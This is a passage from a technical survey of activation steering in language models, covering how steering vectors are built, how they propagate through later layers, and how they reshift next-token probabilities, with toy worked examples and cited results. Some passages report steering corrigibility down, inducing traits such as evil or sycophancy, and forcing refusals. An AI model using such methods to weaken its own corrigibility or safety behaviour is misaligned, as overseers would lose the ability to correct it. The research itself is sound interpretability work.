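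Adding a vector is also not equivalent to adding a fixed bias when the strength depends on the state. Lu and colleagues multiply the vector v by α times the state's length. If α is 0.1, they add 0.5v to the state (3, 4), which has length 5, and 1.0v to (6, 8), which has length 10. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) replaces chosen entries x_i with x_i + γ_i x_i. This multiplies each of them by 1 + γ_i, so an entry of zero stays at zero, whereas a nonzero bias would change it.

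The third exception is adding the vector only under some condition, such as when a classifier flags a request as harmful. The rule is then h + cαv, where c is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The model behaves as if it had the new bias on prompts where c stays at 1 throughout, and as if it had the old bias on the rest.

### Replacing, removing, fixing and rotating

Any edit that changes a state h to h* can trivially be written as adding the vector h* − h, so the useful distinction is whether the added vector is the same for every state. The table compares six interventions in the toy model, using r = (0, 1) as the direction of interest. The last two columns give the vector each intervention adds to the states (1, 2) and (1, 4).

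| Intervention | New state | Added to (1, 2) | Added to (1, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding αr, with α = 1 | h + αr | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Patching in h′ = (3, 1) from another run | h′ | (2, −1) | (2, −3) |
| Projecting r out | h − (h·r)r | (0, −2) | (0, −4) |
| Fixing the feature at c = 5 | h + (c − h·r)r | (0, 3) | (0, 1) |
| Rotating by a quarter turn | Rh | (−3, −1) | (−5, −3) |
| Editing weights | h + ΔW x | depends on x | depends on x |

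Activation patching replaces a state or a component's output, h, with the value h′ from another run. For a single prompt and site, this is the same as adding h′ − h, but no fixed vector has the same effect for all prompts. For example, if v is the state for "Love" minus the state for "Hate", adding v once to the "Hate" run at the same site produces exactly the "Love" state. Adding v on any other prompt generally gives a state that neither run produced.

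Projecting out a direction r, also called directional ablation, means adding r with strength −h·r. *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) writes the edit as h plus λ times the projection of h on v, so λ = −1 removes the direction. The paper uses this rule to reduce social bias, on the grounds that adding the same amount to every input corrects some too much and others too little. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) also treats addition and ablation as two cases of one steering function.

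Clamping a feature, or fixing it at a value, also adds a vector along a fixed direction, with a strength that depends on the state. In the toy model, clamping leaves both states with a second entry of 5, whereas adding r leaves them with second entries of 3 and 5. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) criticises plain addition because it takes no account of how much of the behaviour is already present, so α alone may not determine how the model behaves afterwards.

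*Angular Steering* (2025) proposes controlling a model's behaviour by rotating its state. One can rotate only the part of the state h that lies in a chosen plane. If P is the projection onto that plane, R the rotation within it and I the identity matrix, the new state is h + (R − I)Ph. The added vector, (R − I)Ph, always lies in the plane, but its direction and length depend on h. The new state has the same length as h.

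Editing the weights of a component that writes to the stream adds ΔW x, where x is the input to the edited matrix. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a popular lightweight form of fine-tuning, restricts ΔW to a product BA of two thin matrices. At rank one, B is a single column b and A is a single row a, so the component adds (a·x)b, which is again a fixed direction with a strength that depends on the input.

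A fixed vector can approximate a weight edit. For each sample, *First-Order Steering* (2026) computes how fast a hidden state changes as one starts to turn up a LoRA adaptation. It then finds the vector with the smallest average squared distance to these rates, which is their mean. The approximation is therefore poor when the rates differ a lot between inputs.

### Building v from contrasting prompts

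Turner and colleagues compute the vectors from only two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". They pad the shorter prompt to the same number of tokens as the longer one, run both through the model, record the states entering the chosen layer, and subtract one set of states from the other. The result contains one vector per token position. After they add it, GPT-2 XL continues "I hate you because" with a declaration of love. The method is quick, but the result reflects every difference between the two prompts, relevant or not.

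Panickssery and colleagues average over many pairs to reduce that noise. Each pair consists of the same multiple-choice question p followed by an answer letter, where c⁺ is the letter that shows the behaviour and c⁻ the other one. The vector is the mean difference

v = (1/n) Σ [ h(p, c⁺) − h(p, c⁻) ]

where n is the number of pairs and h is the state at the answer letter. States at "A" always differ from states at "B", but this difference cancels in the average if the behaviour corresponds to "A" about as often as to "B".

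The tests covered seven behaviours in Llama 2 13B Chat, with 50 held-out questions for each. For corrigibility, here the willingness to accept changes to oneself, the average probability of the answer matching the behaviour was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with the vector added (α = 1) and 0.45 with it subtracted (α = −1). Adding the vector raised the probability for six of the seven behaviours, but for sycophancy it fell from 0.63 to 0.60.

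The contrast can also come from a model's own work. Lu and colleagues sampled 2,048 attempts at 512 maths problems and separated those that reached a correct answer within a token limit from the rest. They scaled each state to length 1, averaged each group and took the difference. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B correctly completed 66.0% of partial attempts of the second kind with the vector added and 26.6% without it. These attempts were at problems not used to compute the vector, but the researchers had used the same problems to choose the layer and strength, so the gain is probably somewhat overstated.

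Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) automates the slow work of writing contrasting prompts by hand. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, the only input is the name and description of a trait. A language model then writes pairs of system prompts, one to bring out the trait and one to suppress it. The researchers take the difference between the states that the two sets of prompts produce at each layer, which gives one vector per layer, and keep the layer with the strongest steering effect. The traits in *Persona vectors* include evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate.

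*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) adapts this to base models, which continue text but don't follow instructions. Its prompts describe a character called Alex, then start a sentence about what Alex would do in a situation. For each trait, it uses five pairs of descriptions and 20 questions to build the vector, and another 20 questions to test it. A language model scores the answers for the trait and for coherence.

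### Taking v from classifiers, autoencoders and attention heads

A linear classifier that separates two kinds of hidden state provides a direction, its weight vector. Choi and Weber trained classifiers to tell anger from joy in Llama-3-70B-Instruct and used their weights for steering. Three people rated the steered model's sentences on scales from 1 to 10. The average emotional tone was 7.88 when the model was steered directly toward joy and 1.07 when it was steered toward anger. But the angry sentences scored only 2.47 for coherence, and about 40% of their recognisable words were expletives. The raters saw no unsteered sentences, so the scores don't show how far each vector moved the model from its usual tone.

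A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few directions, chosen from tens of thousands:

h ≈ b + f_1(h)w_1 + f_2(h)w_2 + …

Here b is a constant and most of the weights f_i(h) are zero. Each direction w_i belongs to a "feature" and can serve as v. Clamping feature i at c means adding (c − f_i(h))w_i. Training the autoencoder doesn't require contrasting examples, but someone then has to find the right feature, and Bao and colleagues note that the autoencoder may not contain one for the desired concept.

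Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, build v from the outputs of attention heads. They give the model prompts with worked examples of a task, such as words followed by their antonyms, and average each head's output at the last token. To find out which heads matter, they shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the model can no longer infer the task, and patch one head's average output into the run. The increase in the probability of the correct answer is that head's score. They average the scores over many tasks and select the top heads, ten in the case of GPT-J. The function vector for a task is

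v = Σ ā_j

where ā_j is the average output of selected head j on that task. Head outputs are terms in the running sum, so their total has the right form to add to a hidden state. Patching serves here only to choose the heads, and the use of the finished vector is an ordinary addition.

### Training v by gradient descent

All the methods so far compute v from activations or borrow it from something trained for another purpose. One can also search for the vector that best produces the desired text. With the model's own weights frozen, gradient descent adjusts v to minimise

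−log p(y | x; h ← h + αv)

averaged over prompts x and target responses y. Bao and colleagues used 72 such examples per concept, with responses written by GPT-4o-mini.

Only the product αv affects the model, but treating α and v separately matters for training. The usual optimiser, Adam, changes each number by roughly its learning rate at every step, almost regardless of the size of the gradient, and a change in v moves the added vector by α times as much. Earlier work that kept α at 1 during training scored 0.072 with Gemma-2-2B and 0.024 with Gemma-2-9B, on the same kind of 0 to 2 scale as before. Bao and colleagues also train α, and derive that its learning rate should be proportional to √d and that of v to 1/√d. Vectors trained this way and added at every position scored 0.736 and 0.821 with the same two models.

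They also compile results for other methods on AxBench, a benchmark for making models express given concepts. With Gemma-2-9B, mean differences score 0.322, autoencoder features score 0.546, and the best trained vector, which acts only on prompt tokens, scores 0.905. Asking for the concept in the prompt scores higher, at 1.075. With Gemma-2-2B, however, trained vectors beat prompting (0.803 against 0.698), and with Qwen2.5-32B they beat it slightly (1.102 against 1.060).

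### Which states to build v from

The low score for mean differences may be due as much to the states being averaged as to the averaging itself. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, tested this with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and 20 targets, such as mentioning dogs, using many emoji or refusing. They added every vector in the same way, during generation only, but varied the text and positions they derived the vectors from. They counted a steered answer as a success if it showed the target and was still readable.

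| Text used to build v | State at the last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Instruction, question and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

These are success rates averaged over the three models. States from the answers alone work worst, even though the answers visibly contain the target behaviour. The best states come from the end of the prompt, just before the model begins to answer. Ye and colleagues conclude that a good vector captures what the model is about to do, which can differ from what the text already contains.

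Averages over the prompt and the answer together also do fairly well, and slightly beat the last prompt token in Qwen2.5-7B. Ye and colleagues suggest this is because a model in the middle of an emoji-filled answer is also about to write more emoji. To test this, they took a direction from states just before the behaviour and projected it out of the vectors built from prompt and answer. The success rate fell from 0.521 to 0.305 in Gemma-2-9B, and by smaller amounts in the other two models.

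They also distinguished between the two accounts using 16 tasks, such as giving an antonym, that are complete once the answer appears. On these tasks, states from before the answer steered the model far better than averages over text that included the answer.

States at the end of a prompt also reflect the question and the opening words of the reply. Tail subtraction is meant to remove these influences. It pairs a full prompt, containing an instruction and examples, with a version that keeps only the final question and the start of the answer. Both versions end in the same words, so the difference between their last states comes from the instruction and examples. Averaging these differences raised the success rate in Gemma-2-9B to 0.863, compared with 0.601 for an ordinary contrast with negative examples and 0.288 for averaging positive examples without subtraction. The three methods ranked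 in the same order in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

The absolute rates are biased upward because each is the best result from a search over layers and strengths. When the researchers chose these settings on separate questions, states from the end of the prompt still worked better than averages over answers. They did not test base models or models with more than 9 billion parameters.

An optimiser can also write the text from which a steering vector is derived. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) found that, in Gemma-2-2B, a vector recovered from optimised text produced German replies to 80% of 30 English prompts, compared with 90% for the original "answer in German" vector.

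## How an added vector passes through later layers and token positions

An added vector changes the last hidden state in two ways. It is a term in the running sum itself, and it changes the input of every later block, so those blocks write something different. Suppose someone adds αv after block ℓ at position t. Let b_t^(k)(α) be what block k then writes at that position. The last state is

h_t^(L)(α) = h_t^(ℓ) + αv + b_t^(ℓ+1)(α) + … + b_t^(L)(α)

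In the unchanged run, α is 0. Subtracting that run removes h_t^(ℓ), which is the same in both, and leaves the displacement of the last state:

h_t^(L)(α) − h_t^(L)(0) = αv + R_t(α)

R_t(α) = [b_t^(ℓ+1)(α) − b_t^(ℓ+1)(0)] + … + [b_t^(L)(α) − b_t^(L)(0)]

The term αv is the direct path, which the residual connections carry unchanged to the end of the stream. R_t(α) is the downstream response. The split is exact for any α. The architecture guarantees the direct path, but R_t(α) depends on the trained weights and the prompt, and it can reinforce αv, cancel it or point in another direction. In the simplified model that Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse, R_t(α) is zero because only the unembedding follows the addition.

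The toy model needs a second block whose output depends on its input. The state after block 1 is (0, 1). Let block 2 write (1, 1 + max(0, h₁ − 1)), where h₁ is the first entry of the state it receives. Without intervention, h₁ is 0, so block 2 writes (1, 1) as before and the final state is (1, 2). Adding (α, 0) after block 1, without normalisation, gives the following results.

| α | State entering block 2 | Block 2 writes | Last state | "yes" logit minus "no" logit |
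|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | −1 |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 1) | (1, 1) | (1.5, 2) | −0.5 |
| 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | 0 |
| 2 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | (3, 3) | 0 |
| 5 | (5, 1) | (1, 5) | (6, 6) | 0 |

Up to α = 1, the response is zero and the gap closes at the rate the direct path predicts. Above α = 1, R(α) = (0, α − 1), so every further push toward "yes" produces an equal push toward "no". With α = 2, the same vector put "yes" ahead when it was added after the last block, but adding it here only produces a tie.

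The first entry of the last state keeps growing with α, so all of the added vector v is still present after block 2. Measuring only how much of v is left at the end would therefore miss the cancellation, which appears only in the difference between the two logits.

### The first-order approximation

For small α the response is nearly proportional to α, and calculus gives the factor. Block k turns a state h into h + F_k(h), where F_k(h) is its write. Let ∂F_k be the d × d matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which entry i of the write changes with entry j of the state. A small displacement e that enters block k comes out as e + ∂F_k e, or (I + ∂F_k)e, where I is the identity matrix. Passing it through all the remaining blocks gives

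J = (I + ∂F_L) · · · (I + ∂F_(ℓ+2)) (I + ∂F_(ℓ+1))

h_t^(L)(α) − h_t^(L)(0) ≈ αJv

J is the Jacobian of the last state with respect to the changed one. Multiplying out the brackets gives I, plus each ∂F_k on its own, plus products of two or more. I is the direct path, and a single ∂F_k is one block's response to the added vector. A product such as ∂F_9 ∂F_7 is block 9's response to the resulting change in block 7's output. Six blocks remain after block 6 in GPT-2 small, so there are 2⁶ = 64 terms, each corresponding to one route through the remaining blocks. Veit and colleagues counted the same kind of routes in image classifiers. For a small enough added vector, the contributions of these routes sum to the total change in the last state.

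The matrices depend on the states at which they are evaluated, so J differs from prompt to prompt. In the toy model, block 2's output doesn't change near (0, 1), so J = I and the gap closes as α grows. If another prompt produces the state (2, 1) after block 1, ∂F_2 has a 1 in its second row and first column, so J(1, 0) = (1, 1) and even the smallest addition leaves the gap unchanged. The Jacobian lens averages such matrices over a thousand prompts, so it cannot capture this variation.

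In a real model there are at least three reasons for it. The slopes of the nonlinear functions in the MLPs depend on the input, and so do the attention weights. The third reason is normalisation. With RMSNorm and all g_i equal to 1,

N(h + αv) − N(h) ≈ α v_⊥ / RMS(h)

for small α, where v_⊥ is the part of v at right angles to h. Later components therefore hardly notice a small push along the state's own direction, and they notice any push less when the state is long.

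The approximation fails when the Jacobian changes between h and h + αv. If J(a) is the Jacobian at h + av, the exact displacement is the integral of J(a)v from a = 0 to α, whereas the approximation uses J(0) throughout. In the toy model with α = 2, the interval from a = 0 to 1 contributes (1, 0) and the interval from 1 to 2 contributes (1, 1), so the exact displacement is (2, 1), while the approximation gives (2, 0).

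Normalisation also bounds R(α). However large α becomes, each component receives a normalised state of roughly fixed length, which limits what it can write. The direct path has no such bound, so later blocks in a pre-norm model can cancel an added vector only up to some strength. The toy model can keep cancelling at any strength because it has no normalisation before block 2. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, ran into this limit when they first explored states along straight lines. Far along those lines, a block did little more than add a constant vector to the state, so they switched to rotating states at a fixed length.

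### Which positions a change can reach

A vector added after block ℓ at position t does not affect earlier positions, because attention never moves information backwards. It can change a later position s only through attention in blocks ℓ + 1 to L. Because the vector was not added at s, it has no direct path there, and the displacement of the last state at s is only R_s(α).

In GPT-2 small, adding a vector after block 6 at " France", position 4 of the prompt "The capital of France is", leaves the states at the first three positions unchanged. It can change seven states at " France", from h_4^(6) to h_4^(12), and six at " is", from h_5^(7) to h_5^(12). At most 13 of the prompt's 65 hidden states therefore differ from those in a run without the added vector.

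If the vector is added after block 12 instead, no attention step remains, so it changes only the logits at that position. The logits at " France" are unused because the prompt already supplies the next token, but those at " is" determine the next token. If the vector changes that token, the next position starts from a different embedding, so every state there can change, including those below the layer of the intervention.

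In the " France" example, the cached keys and values for that token change in blocks 7 to 12, which is 6 × 2 × 768 = 9,216 of the 18,432 numbers that GPT-2 small stores per token. They stay changed after the researcher stops adding the vector, and the heads at every later position continue to use them. Without a cache, the software recomputes the whole text for each new token, and the effect disappears unless the code adds the vector at the same positions again. A researcher who adds vectors only after the prompt can reuse one cached copy of the prompt for every value of α, while adding a vector inside the prompt requires a separate copy for each value.

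Adding the vector at each generated token, rather than only in the prompt, changes each new position directly, and the attention heads there also draw on all the earlier changed positions. The total disturbance at the fiftieth generated token can therefore be quite different from that at the first, even with the same α. This may be part of why Bao and colleagues' vectors damaged arithmetic so much more when added at every position than when added at four prompt tokens.

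In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) added concept vectors to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the tokens of a single sentence and asked the model, in effect, whether it had noticed. With α = 5 at layer 0, the logit of "YES" at the answer position rose by 3.19 relative to "NO". They added nothing at the answer position itself, so the whole shift came from the effect of the earlier additions on later computation. The shift was 3.22 for questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater, so it was not a sign that the model had noticed anything.

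In a harder test, the model had to identify which of ten sentences had received the vector. With α = 5 at layer 2, it was right 88% of the time, where chance is 10%. When the vector was added at layer 11 or later, the model did no better than chance. To trace the vector's effect through later layers, the researchers used five sentences and recorded how attention from the final position changed. In layer 3, just after the addition, each of the 32 heads increased its attention most toward the changed sentence in every trial. In layers 20 to 31, the heads did so 37% of the time on average, where chance is 20%.

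### Plateaus around ordinary states

Several experiments suggest that small additions often have very little effect on the output. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, took the state after the first block of GPT-2 small at the last of ten tokens and rotated it in random directions, keeping its length fixed. They measured the change in the output with the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are equal and grows as they diverge. The output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. When they started from an artificial state, drawn at random with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the output changed straight away. They call the region around a real state where the output barely changes an activation plateau.

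Heimersheim, who ran the experiments, cautioned that this might only show that GPT-2 behaves strangely on unfamiliar states. He also reported that rotating toward another real state leaves the plateau sooner than rotating in a random direction, but later said a flaw in the baseline might explain much of the difference.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, avoided artificial starting points. They took pairs of prompts and moved the state after the first block, at the last position, in a straight line from A to B:

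A + α(B − A), with α from 0 to 1

One experiment added a natural activation change, B − A, at increasing strength α and recorded how far the last state moved, as a fraction of its movement at α = 1. For pairs such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" in place of "very", the curve was flat, jumped, then flattened again. For near-synonyms such as "breathtaking" and "spectacular", the curve was close to a straight line.

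Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump was sharper in larger models of the Qwen2 and OLMo families, which ranged from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. It also became sharper during training, while untrained models gave nearly straight lines, so models learn the plateaus. GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models showed similar results, but Gemma did not.

A curve can be flat even if R does not cancel the direct path. Hidden states have much larger norms at the end of a model than near the start, so an early addition that arrives intact may be tiny compared with the total movement at α = 1. The curve may be flat only because later blocks have not amplified the addition yet.

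Finlayson and colleagues found signs that later blocks in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B actively pull unusual states toward ordinary ones, an effect they attribute mainly to the MLPs. Real states usually get longer from block to block. Artificial states with matching mean and covariance got shorter in many layers, which can happen only if a block adds a vector that points partly against the state. After some more layers, the artificial states in Llama grew at about the same rate as real ones. A steered state differs from a random artificial one, so the effect on a given steering vector could be weaker.

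They describe the space of states as divided into basins, where later layers bring nearby states closer together, separated by ridges, where small differences grow. On this account, steering works when it carries a state over a ridge. They tested this by adding the difference between average Chinese and average English states at layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B, choosing α separately for each token so that the state would land at the bottom of the next basin. On 10,000 tokens of general web text, the most likely next token was non-Chinese 6.61% of the time, compared with 8.18% for the best fixed α and 3.92% when the best possible α was chosen for every token. The basins therefore help predict a good α, but they account for less than half of the possible improvement over a fixed one.

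Directions also differ in how soon they leave the plateau. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested whether directions that stand for a concept are special in this respect. They built 33 of them from contrasting prompts (for gender, wealth, languages and so on), rotated states at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B toward pairs of these directions, and recorded when the second-to-last layer had moved by a set amount. If x and y are the sideways movements along the two directions, and x₁ and y₁ the movements needed along each one alone, the edge of the plateau fits

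(x/x₁)^p + (y/y₁)^p = 1

When p = 2, a mixture of the two directions is as effective as either direction alone at the same length. When p is higher, the mixture must be longer to have the same effect. The median p was 2.30 for concept directions and between 1.97 and 2.02 for three kinds of control. Values were similar in five other models. The main model belongs to the family that Janiak and colleagues had named as an exception.

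The difference from the controls is consistent but small. If two directions are equally sensitive, an even mixture must be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as either one alone to have the same effect, which is about 1.05 times for p = 2.3. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true value of p is probably higher, because their directions only approximate the ones the model uses. In a small network with known features, p was 3–3.4 and fell to 2.3–2.6 when they tilted the directions moderately. They also accept that plateaus may be unrelated to error correction and could reflect a more general robustness acquired in training.

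### Later layers that oppose a change

To measure compensation, Hahami and colleagues took the difference between the changed and unchanged states after each layer and calculated its component along the added vector v. At a changed position, this component starts at α, and the direct path alone would keep it there, but it shrank roughly exponentially over the following layers. The component is an absolute length, so growth in the states can't explain the decline. R must therefore contain something close to −αv.

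Some of this opposition happens even when no vector is added. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what each layer writes with what the next layer writes, over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the two writes pointed partly in opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Layers further apart did not show this pattern. It was absent in an OLMo model 5% of the way through training and had begun to appear by 21%.

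One experiment tested whether a layer reacts to the previous layer's output by adding αa to its input, where a is the vector the previous layer had just written and α runs from −1 to 1. As α increased, the layer's own output pointed more strongly against a. When a was removed entirely (α = −1), some layers, mostly early ones, wrote a vector in the same direction as a, partly replacing it. This resembles "self-repair", the tendency of later components to compensate for deleted ones.

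They then calculated ∂F for the second layer of such pairs in Llama 3.1 8B and looked at the fifty directions along which a had its largest components. The layer's response rates along these directions clustered around −1 and 0.5. In terms of I + ∂F, a rate of −1 multiplies the pushed component by 0, erasing it within one layer, while a rate of 0.5 multiplies it by 1.5. Across the whole layer, about 3,000 of the 4,096 rates were negative.

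Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this is why steering sometimes needs very large strengths. They found that the opposition weakens once a layer's output is more than doubled, which would fit the bound on R. But they pushed along what layers ordinarily write, not along steering vectors, and the fifty directions account for only a little over 15% of the variance of a. It is unclear how much of a typical steering vector lies in directions that the next layer erases.

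Opposition between adjacent layers cannot be the cause of plateaus in general, because GPT-2 and Phi, the two families without it, also have plateaus.

### Changing attention queries instead

The persistence of the direct path matters most in comparison with an intervention that has none. A change to a head's query alters only the weights with which it averages the values, so its output remains a weighted average of the same values, however strong the change. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026), in *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, compared the two types of intervention at layer 17, using the average over positions of

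‖h_steered^(ℓ) − h_base^(ℓ)‖ / ‖h_base^(ℓ)‖

at each later layer. Changes to the stream produced deviations 10 to 100 times as large as changes to the queries, and they persisted through the later layers. Since this measure divides by the length of the state, a direct path of constant length would fade as the states grow. If the deviation stays level all the same, later blocks must be adding to it, which is the opposite of what Hahami and colleagues saw after an early addition.

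Two interventions with the same strength setting may not be equally effective, so the gap in size alone is weak evidence. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas therefore also varied the strength on a task where the model writes a path through a grid, such as a short or a safe one. Query changes achieved similar success with much less change to the next-token probabilities.

### Carry-over from one token to the next

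In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Morise (2026) tried to measure whether a single addition has a lasting effect, which would make repeating it unnecessary. He fed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a prepared text token by token, added αv at layer 16 for one token only, and used sparse autoencoders to record which features were active in that layer and four later ones. He repeated this for 200 texts, at four positions in each. The vector was meant to make the model ask a certain type of question, so he calculated how much the pattern of active features differed from the pattern in real questions of that type.

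At layer 16, the difference plotted against α was roughly a parabola, with its minimum at a moderate α. The curves at layers 20, 24, 28 and 31 had similar shapes, with minima at similar values of α. Later blocks therefore did not erase the addition's orderly effect. The heights of the curves can't be compared across layers because each layer has its own autoencoder.

Morise measured carry-over to the next token at layer 16 again, where he had added the vector. He found little and concluded that one should add the vector at every step. But attention can carry a change to later positions only in the blocks above layer 16, so with a fixed text the next token's state at that layer cannot change at all. The curve still depended on α, but only because each measurement pooled four tokens, including the changed one. Carry-over through attention would have to appear at layers 20 to 31 of the next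 token, for which he reports no results.

For one step, Morise also kept the token the model itself chose, so the added vector could influence later positions through the text. This made little difference to the next measurement, but that measurement pooled four tokens, and only one of them could differ.

Finlayson and colleagues give an example in which adding a vector at one token was enough. They asked Llama 3 8B Instruct why the sky is blue and added a refusal vector only at the first token of the response, with a higher strength than usual. The model refused to answer, and the states at later tokens lay in the same basin as those of ordinary refusals. Refusal may be an especially easy case, since the first few words of a response largely determine whether it is a refusal. A style that has to show in every sentence would probably require adding the vector repeatedly.

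The text can also work against the vector. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B sometimes stops partway through a steered answer, starts again and gives a better one, even though the steering continues. This happened in 3.8% of its responses, compared with fewer than 1% for every other model in the study.

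## How the added vector changes next-token probabilities

The effect on the output is easiest to calculate when only the unembedding comes after the addition. Let h be the state that the unembedding reads, and u_i the row of W_U for token i. Adding δ to h changes the logit of token i from u_i·h to u_i·h + u_i·δ. The softmax exponentiates the logits, so a term added to a logit becomes a factor on the probability:

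p_i(δ) = p_i exp(u_i·δ) / Z

Z = p_1 exp(u_1·δ) + … + p_V exp(u_V·δ)

Here p_i is the probability without the addition and V is the size of the vocabulary. Dividing by Z makes the new probabilities sum to one. The formula is exact for δ of any size.

In the toy model without normalisation, if the state is (1, 2) and δ is (2, 0), the dot products of δ with the three rows are 2, 0 and 0, and Z is about 2.56.

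| Token | Before | exp(u·δ) | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.245 | 7.389 | 1.808 | 0.705 |
| no | 0.665 | 1 | 0.665 | 0.259 |
| maybe | 0.090 | 1 | 0.090 | 0.035 |

The logits of "no" and "maybe" are unchanged, but their probabilities each fall by more than half because "yes" now has a larger share of the total.

Z cancels in the ratio of two probabilities, so the change in log-odds is simple:

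log( p_i(δ) / p_j(δ) ) = log( p_i / p_j ) + (u_i − u_j)·δ

The shift is the same for every prompt, but its effect on a token's probability depends on the token's starting probability. Raising a token's log-odds relative to all other tokens combined by 2 increases its probability from 1% to 6.9%, from 50% to 88%, or from 99% to 99.9%.

A researcher cannot choose the factors independently. In GPT-2 small, δ has 768 entries and there are 50,257 tokens, so tokens with similar rows get similar factors. (The logit-bias setting of some APIs, which changes the logits of individual tokens, has no such restriction.)

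The KL divergence between the old and new distributions is the average of log(p_i / p_i(δ)), weighted by p_i. By the first formula, that logarithm is log Z − u_i·δ, so

KL(p ‖ p(δ)) = log Z − E_p[u·δ] ≈ ½ Var_p(u·δ) for small δ

E_p and Var_p are the mean and variance over tokens drawn from p. The approximation comes from the expansion of log Z, whose first two terms are the mean and half the variance. For δ = (2, 0), the exact value is 0.452 and the approximation is 0.370. For δ = (0.2, 0), the exact value is 0.00382 and the approximation is 0.00370.

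The distortion grows roughly with the square of the strength. It is zero if δ raises every logit equally, and small if the model is almost certain of the next token, because the variance is then small.

### Adding the vector before normalisation

Real models normalise the last state before computing the logits. In the toy model, adding (2, 0) to (1, 2) before RMSNorm gives (3, 2), which normalises to (1.177, 0.784). The probabilities are then 0.504, 0.341 and 0.155. The logit of "no" falls from 1.265 to 0.784, although δ has no component along the row for "no". This happens because increasing the first entry increases the divisor, which makes the normalised second entry smaller.

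The table shows what happens as α grows along (1, 0).

| α | "yes", "no", "maybe" without normalisation | With RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.245, 0.665, 0.090 | 0.293, 0.551, 0.156 |
| 2 | 0.705, 0.259, 0.035 | 0.504, 0.341, 0.155 |
| 5 | 0.980, 0.018, 0.002 | 0.599, 0.245, 0.157 |
| limit | 1, 0, 0 | 0.673, 0.164, 0.164 |

Without normalisation "yes" eventually takes everything. With it, the normalised state approaches (1.414, 0) and "yes" levels off at 0.673.

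The reweighting formula still holds exactly if δ is the change in the normalised last state. When the vector is added at an earlier layer, αv + R(α) causes this change. The change depends on the prompt, so the same αv no longer shifts the log-odds by the same amount for every prompt.

### A model simple enough to solve

Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive the effect of α in full for their simplified model, which has no blocks or normalisation. Its vocabulary is divided into non-overlapping, equal-sized groups called concepts, such as lowercase, uppercase and Greek letters. Each context contains tokens from a single concept. The probability that token z comes next depends only on whether z belongs to that concept, and is higher if it does.

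The analysis also assumes perfect training, meaning that the model's probabilities equal those in the data. Real text violates most of these assumptions, since contexts mix topics and few concepts correspond to a fixed list of tokens. Perfect training is at least nearly attainable in the setting analyzed. On one such dataset, training reached a loss of 1.3318, where the minimum is about 1.3317.

The steering vector is a mean difference between contexts that belong to the target concept and contexts that don't. For each token, let M(z) be its average log probability after the first kind of context minus its average log probability after the second. In this model u_z·v equals M(z) plus a constant that is the same for all tokens and cancels in the softmax. The steered probability is therefore

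p_α(z) = p(z) exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) exp(αM(z′))

which is the exact formula again. Differentiating it gives

dp_α(z)/dα = p_α(z) [ M(z) − M̄(α) ]

where M̄(α) is the average of M over the steered distribution. A token gains probability while its M is above that average and loses it once the average has overtaken it. The average always rises with α, because its rate of change is the variance of M. Tokens with the highest M therefore keep rising, those with the lowest M keep falling, and every other token rises to a single peak and then declines.

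Adding α(2, 1) to the state (−4, −1) can produce such a peak in the toy model without normalisation. Here u·v is 2 for "yes", 1 for "no" and 0 for "maybe".

| α | "yes" | "no" | "maybe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.013 | 0.265 | 0.721 |
| 1 | 0.063 | 0.468 | 0.468 |
| 2 | 0.212 | 0.576 | 0.212 |
| 3 | 0.468 | 0.468 | 0.063 |
| 4 | 0.721 | 0.265 | 0.013 |

The probability of "no" peaks at α = 2, where the average of u·v reaches 1. Someone who tested only α = 1 and α = 3 would conclude that the vector has no effect on "no".

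In the simplified model, M is positive for every token of the target concept and zero or negative for all others, so the probabilities of the other tokens peak at smaller values of α. There is a range of α between those peaks and the peaks of the target tokens where the concept is still gaining probability and the distribution has not yet concentrated on a few tokens. The positions of the peaks and the best α both depend on the prompt.

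Adding up the target tokens gives the probability F(α) of the whole concept, which satisfies

log( F(α) / (1 − F(α)) ) = r + ν(α)

Here r is the log-odds without steering. The slope of ν is the average M inside the concept minus the average M outside it, both under the steered distribution. For the target concept this slope is always positive, so F rises along an S-shaped curve. The curve would be exactly logistic if the slope were constant.

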